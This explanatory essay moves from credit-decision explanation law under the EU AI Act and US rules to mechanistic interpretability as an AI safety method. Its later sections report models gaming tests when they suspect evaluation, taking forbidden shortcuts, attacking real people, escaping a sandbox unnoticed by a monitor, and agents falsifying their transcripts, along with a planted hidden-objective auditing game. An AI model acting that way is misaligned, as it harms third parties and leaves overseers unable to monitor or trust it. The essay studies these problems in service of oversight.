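The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that include its accuracy. In lending, the user is the bank, so Article 13 gives the applicant no direct rights. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can ask the bank to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. This right also covers decisions in which a human took part.

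Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published nine days before that date, postponed Article 13 and most other duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists what applies in December 2026, including bans on certain practices, rules for general-purpose models and duties to disclose AI-generated content.

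Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August, but it may have almost no effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, and the amending regulation exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for any credit model it is using in December 2026. A court could interpret the rules more favorably to applicants, but an applicant who wants reasons now is better off relying on the GDPR.

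That may remain true, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the article entered the Act with little discussion and expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

### Refused credit in the United States

American law is narrower but in some ways more exact. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

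The commentary describes ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those averages were 25 points for late payments, 18 for debt and 17 for credit history. The refused applicant is 10 points short on payments, 13 short on debt and 8 ahead on history, so the letter should list debt first and payment record second. This works because the bank's table, like any additive model, gives separate points for each factor. A lender using a neural network needs a post-hoc method to divide up the score, because the network doesn't give separate points.

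The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, told lenders in a 2022 circular that an algorithm's complexity was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. It also warned that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This warning is close to Rudin's argument about faithfulness. The circular may no longer be in force, because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B and does not depend on the circular.

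| Rule | Reasons for one decision | General information | Model people can follow | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | Yes | Not required | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | Yes, for the bank | Not required | Postponed to December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Only the AI system's role | Not required | Applies formally, perhaps with little effect |
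| US credit rules | Yes | No | Not required | Apply |

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin objected in 2018 that the GDPR required only an explanation and left unclear whether it had to match what the model did. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since settled part of this by requiring the company to describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of some other procedure breaks the law. The explanation still need not be complete, and a false one may go unnoticed. CK had reason to be suspicious because her score contradicted the refusal. An applicant given a believable but wrong reason would not, and would need a regulator or court to examine the model.

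Rudin doubts that companies will solve the problem voluntarily, because they profit from secret models and often face no consequences when those models are wrong. Her example is BreezoMeter, whose air quality predictions Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. BreezoMeter rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. She writes that the US government's free air quality index would have been reliable.

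Her stronger proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Since companies would lose income from licensing secret models, she suggests paying the developers of interpretable ones a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from uses where machine learning would help. Her weaker proposal is to require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy, if any, was worth the loss of understanding.

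The ban would be hard to apply in close cases, because someone has to decide what counts as equal performance. If two models disagree on one case in ten, a test on 1,000 cases measures the difference in their accuracy only to within about two percentage points. IBM's two rules in the FICO challenge were about two points behind the best models, so a company and a regulator could argue over whether the rules had matched those models. A seller that hardly looked for a good interpretable model can also truthfully report that it found none. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to discourage this, which seems optimistic unless outsiders can get the data and try to build such a model themselves.

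The reporting duty is the better place to start because it imposes little burden and would produce the evidence a ban needs. Both proposals depend on testing more than Rudin's dispute with defenders of black boxes might suggest. She would ban a black box only after a test had shown that nothing would be lost by doing so, and that test must meet the matching condition like any other.

### Regulating by test results

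Someone who accepts the testing argument would have the law limit errors and leave the choice of model to the company. Medical device regulation already works partly this way. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the kind of place where doctors would use it. The program detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

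A regulator can check an error rate more easily than whether thousands of refusal letters give the true reasons. Error rates can also reveal unfairness that individual letters don't show. If a bank wrongly refuses twice as many women as men, each woman may get a letter that accurately cites her debts, and only a count across all applicants will show the pattern.

Lending is harder to test than eye screening, though. Specialists can examine the same eyes and say who was ill, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only those it accepted, much as the pneumonia records covered only asthmatics who had received intensive care. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Five hundred such loans would show their default rate to within about four percentage points, but the bank would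 lose money on some of them. Without such an experiment, there would be little data for enforcing a legal limit on wrongful refusals.

Even with the experiment, an error rate describes applicants as a group. CK wanted to know why a company thought she could not pay €10 a month, and she could not have learned this from the model's average accuracy.

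## Reading a model's internals as a safety method

Dun & Bradstreet could presumably have looked up how it scored CK, but a large language model's method exists only as billions of weights, so the developer usually cannot look up why the model gave an answer.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can follow from the start, whereas these researchers take a finished network, however complicated, and look for the parts that produce its behaviour. The post-hoc explanations she objects to also deal with finished models, but they usually imitate only the outputs. Mechanistic researchers examine the numbers a network computes between its input and output, and change some of them to see how its behaviour changes. Many hope to find dangerous behaviour that tests would miss.

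### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A made-up network, far smaller than Caruana's, illustrates the method. It takes a pneumonia patient's notes as input and has two neurons, each of which holds one number for that patient, called an activation. The network calculates the risk of death by multiplying the first activation by −2 and the second by 3, then adding the results to a constant.

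| What the notes mention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Old age | 0 | 1 | +3 |
| Smoking | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1.2 |

In this example, asthma, old age and smoking are features, each with its own pattern of activations. Neuron 1 responds to both asthma and smoking, so nobody could tell what it detects by watching it alone. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more features than it has neurons. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. But a patient with mild asthma (0.6) and fairly advanced age (0.8) would produce the same activations as a smoker.

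A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack the features. Researchers record the activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ for many patients, and the autoencoder learns a set of patterns from which it can rebuild each record. If the rebuilt activations are *b*₁ and *b*₂ and the strengths of the three features are *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, training minimises

(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + λ(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)

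where λ is the price of using features, much like the price of a rule in CORELS. Take the record (0.6, 0.8). Smoking at strength 1 rebuilds it perfectly for a price of λ. Asthma at 0.6 plus old age at 0.8 also rebuilds it perfectly, but for 1.4λ, so the autoencoder settles on smoking. The price keeps most strengths at zero, which is why the method is called sparse.

Researchers guess what each of the autoencoder's features stands for by reading the notes that activate it most strongly. They then look for a circuit, a chain of connected features that produces some behaviour. In this network, the word "inhaler" might activate the asthma feature, which lowers the risk score. To check, a researcher can subtract the asthma pattern from a patient's activations and let the network finish the calculation. If the score rises by 2, the feature was lowering it. Caruana only assumed that his network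 had learned the asthma pattern, and an experiment like this could have confirmed it.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that pictures of what a neuron responds to can be convincing but misleading. In their example, a neuron responds to random static, but a common method might produce a plain grey square as its ideal input. They also describe tests of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model. Many of the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned.

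A sparse autoencoder is also an imitation of part of the original network, so Rudin's worry about faithfulness applies to it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers may not need one. Cammarata helped to popularise superposition through an image network in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. He now thinks he and his co-author misread it, since no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination. From preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons' responses have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

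Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found single neurons useful. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### The safety argument

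The case for using these methods to make AI safe goes roughly like this:

1. A model may behave well in tests and badly in use, either because it can tell them apart or because use brings situations the tests left out.
2. More tests of the same kind may not reveal this.
3. The computations behind the bad behaviour are somewhere in the network, where researchers could find them in advance.
4. No other method would find the problem as reliably.
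5. So making advanced models safe requires interpretability.

The first two steps challenge the matching condition, as Caruana did in 2017. The mismatch he described came from hospital records, and a well-designed trial could have removed it. A model that recognises tests is a harder case because it might recognise the better trial too. LeCun's comparison with medicine fails here because a drug acts the same whether or not it is being tested. Trial designers often hide who is getting the drug from patients and doctors, but only because people behave differently when they know. As Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, behaving differently when watched defeats testing but doesn't obviously defeat reading the model's computations.

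Some evidence supports the third step. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it fails an exam on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested would have looked successful based on the exam alone, but appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

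But activations only show what a network computes on the input it is given. If a model misbehaves only after a certain password, and no tester types it, the activations may show nothing unusual. The behaviour is still encoded in the weights, which are harder to read. Interpretability is therefore still partly subject to the matching condition. It helps most when the warning sign is active during the test, as an internal representation of being tested would be.

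The fourth step is the weakest, because developers can also make tests more realistic, monitor models in use and restrict what they can do. Someone can accept the first three steps and conclude only that interpretability would help.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

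This puts the matching condition in doubt. A test of such a model mostly estimates

P(failure | the model suspects a test)

whereas its users need

P(failure | the model is at work).

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, but the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if the developer counts every run. If the developer counts only the 120 runs without suspicion, the limit is 3/120, or 2.5%. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

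The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. Considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary use. If the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way there as it did in testing.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, therefore separates awareness of a test from a change in behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for both. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs of test awareness that it could connect to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

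A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but a test that included this line would have understated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating about fivefold.

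Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

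Interpretability can sometimes supply the missing comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described an influential case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with awareness of being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This experiment tests the matching condition directly, although suppressing a pattern can also disturb other things the model is doing.

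### The auditing game

Researchers can test whether such tools find a hidden problem by planting one. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The team invented 52 flaws in such programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal this. The language model also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just a set of habits.

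Four teams that did not know about the model's hidden objective had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The three winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing its flaws, so their wins cannot be credited to interpretability alone. The training data contained documents that described the flaws, and a team that found them had most of the answer. A team could find those documents with sparse autoencoders, but also with an ordinary search. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic's researchers later tried eight techniques separately, but by then they knew what they were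 looking for.

A fairer trial of interpretability would give auditors the model's internals and withhold its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) came close to this, using AI agents as the auditors and testing them with and without a new tool. In the tool, one language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

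The training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description may still be wrong. For this reason, the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. A planted objective is probably easier to find than one that arises by accident, and auditors in a game know there is something to look for.

### Amodei's goal and its critics

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people should not deploy extremely powerful AI without understanding how it works. He wanted something like a brain scan for models that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as more ordinary faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thought AI might become enormously capable around the same time, so he described a race between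 understanding and capability.

He also compared interpretability to a test set. Developers would use other methods to train a model to behave well, then inspect its internals to check whether they had succeeded. As with a test set, if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the inspection, they may end up with one that passes without behaving well.

Amodei spoke in the same week as the 2017 debate, at the NIPS workshop on interpretability in safety-critical settings, but the listing gives no topic for his talk. Jason Yosinski, one of the symposium's organisers, had worked on ways of visualising what neurons respond to, and Leavitt and Morcos wrote their warning at Facebook's AI laboratory, which LeCun had founded. Safety researchers do not seem to cite the debate itself, but parallel arguments are easier to find. For example, Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial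 Intelligence* that deep learning has progressed through "alchemical" experimentation and that its performance has advanced faster than scientific understanding.

A similar exchange began in 2018, when Vincent Vanhoucke, a Google researcher, argued that a mechanistic account of a neural network is intractable. He wrote that people mostly invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and that networks do tasks that are just as hard to explain. He argued that requiring models whose internals people can follow would make them perform worse and so hurt everyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a network is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every neuron and rerun the network with slightly different inputs. He added that an explainer who saw only a deceptive system's outputs could invent an innocent explanation for any of them, while one who saw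 the internals might detect the deception.

Nanda was less hopeful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from May 2025. He doubted that any current approach could detect deception in a very capable model with high reliability. The tools make errors, nobody has a complete list of a model's features, and failing to find deception does not show that there is none. His own team had recently found sparse autoencoders worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. He still wanted interpretability as one of several defences. In an invented example, tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal scan misses 40%. Together they miss only 8% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if the scan also misses every model that the tests miss.

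Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further that month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect an explanation of one to be short enough to understand. In their view, more than a decade of work had produced little of practical use. This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model, but a safety check may need only one fact about it, such as whether it is treating the present situation as a test. Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to study models' internals, but preferred to start from broad patterns across many neurons and find out how those patterns affect behaviour without tracing every circuit.

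A network's behaviour may also have more than one mechanistic explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The team found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly and many interpretations of a single circuit, all of which passed the usual checks.

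This resembles Rudin's Rashomon set, but with competing explanations instead of competing models. It matters most for safety when two explanations agree on every input researchers have tried but differ on one they haven't. Researchers then need another experiment to choose between them, as they would with any scientific theory. Cammarata's account of the car circuit went uncorrected for years, although researchers could have checked its prediction that some later neuron would recover the car.

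### From explaining everything to catching problems

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change its approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that over the previous year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. They said they would measure progress by results on testable tasks.

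Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better.

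Lindsey's more urgent reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their working. Developers mostly monitor models by reading what they write and do, including that working. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

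AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly guarded version, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

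The written records used to investigate an incident can also be unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. As Henry recounts, the agents had looked into ways to falsify those transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those they evaluated. The reports do not mention anyone examining the model's activations, and afterwards the investigators could not even query the model.

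Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on its tools for turning activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This leaves Anthropic well short of Amodei's hope of being able to detect most problems by 2027. Reaching that goal would not require a complete explanation of a model, which the team no longer puts first.
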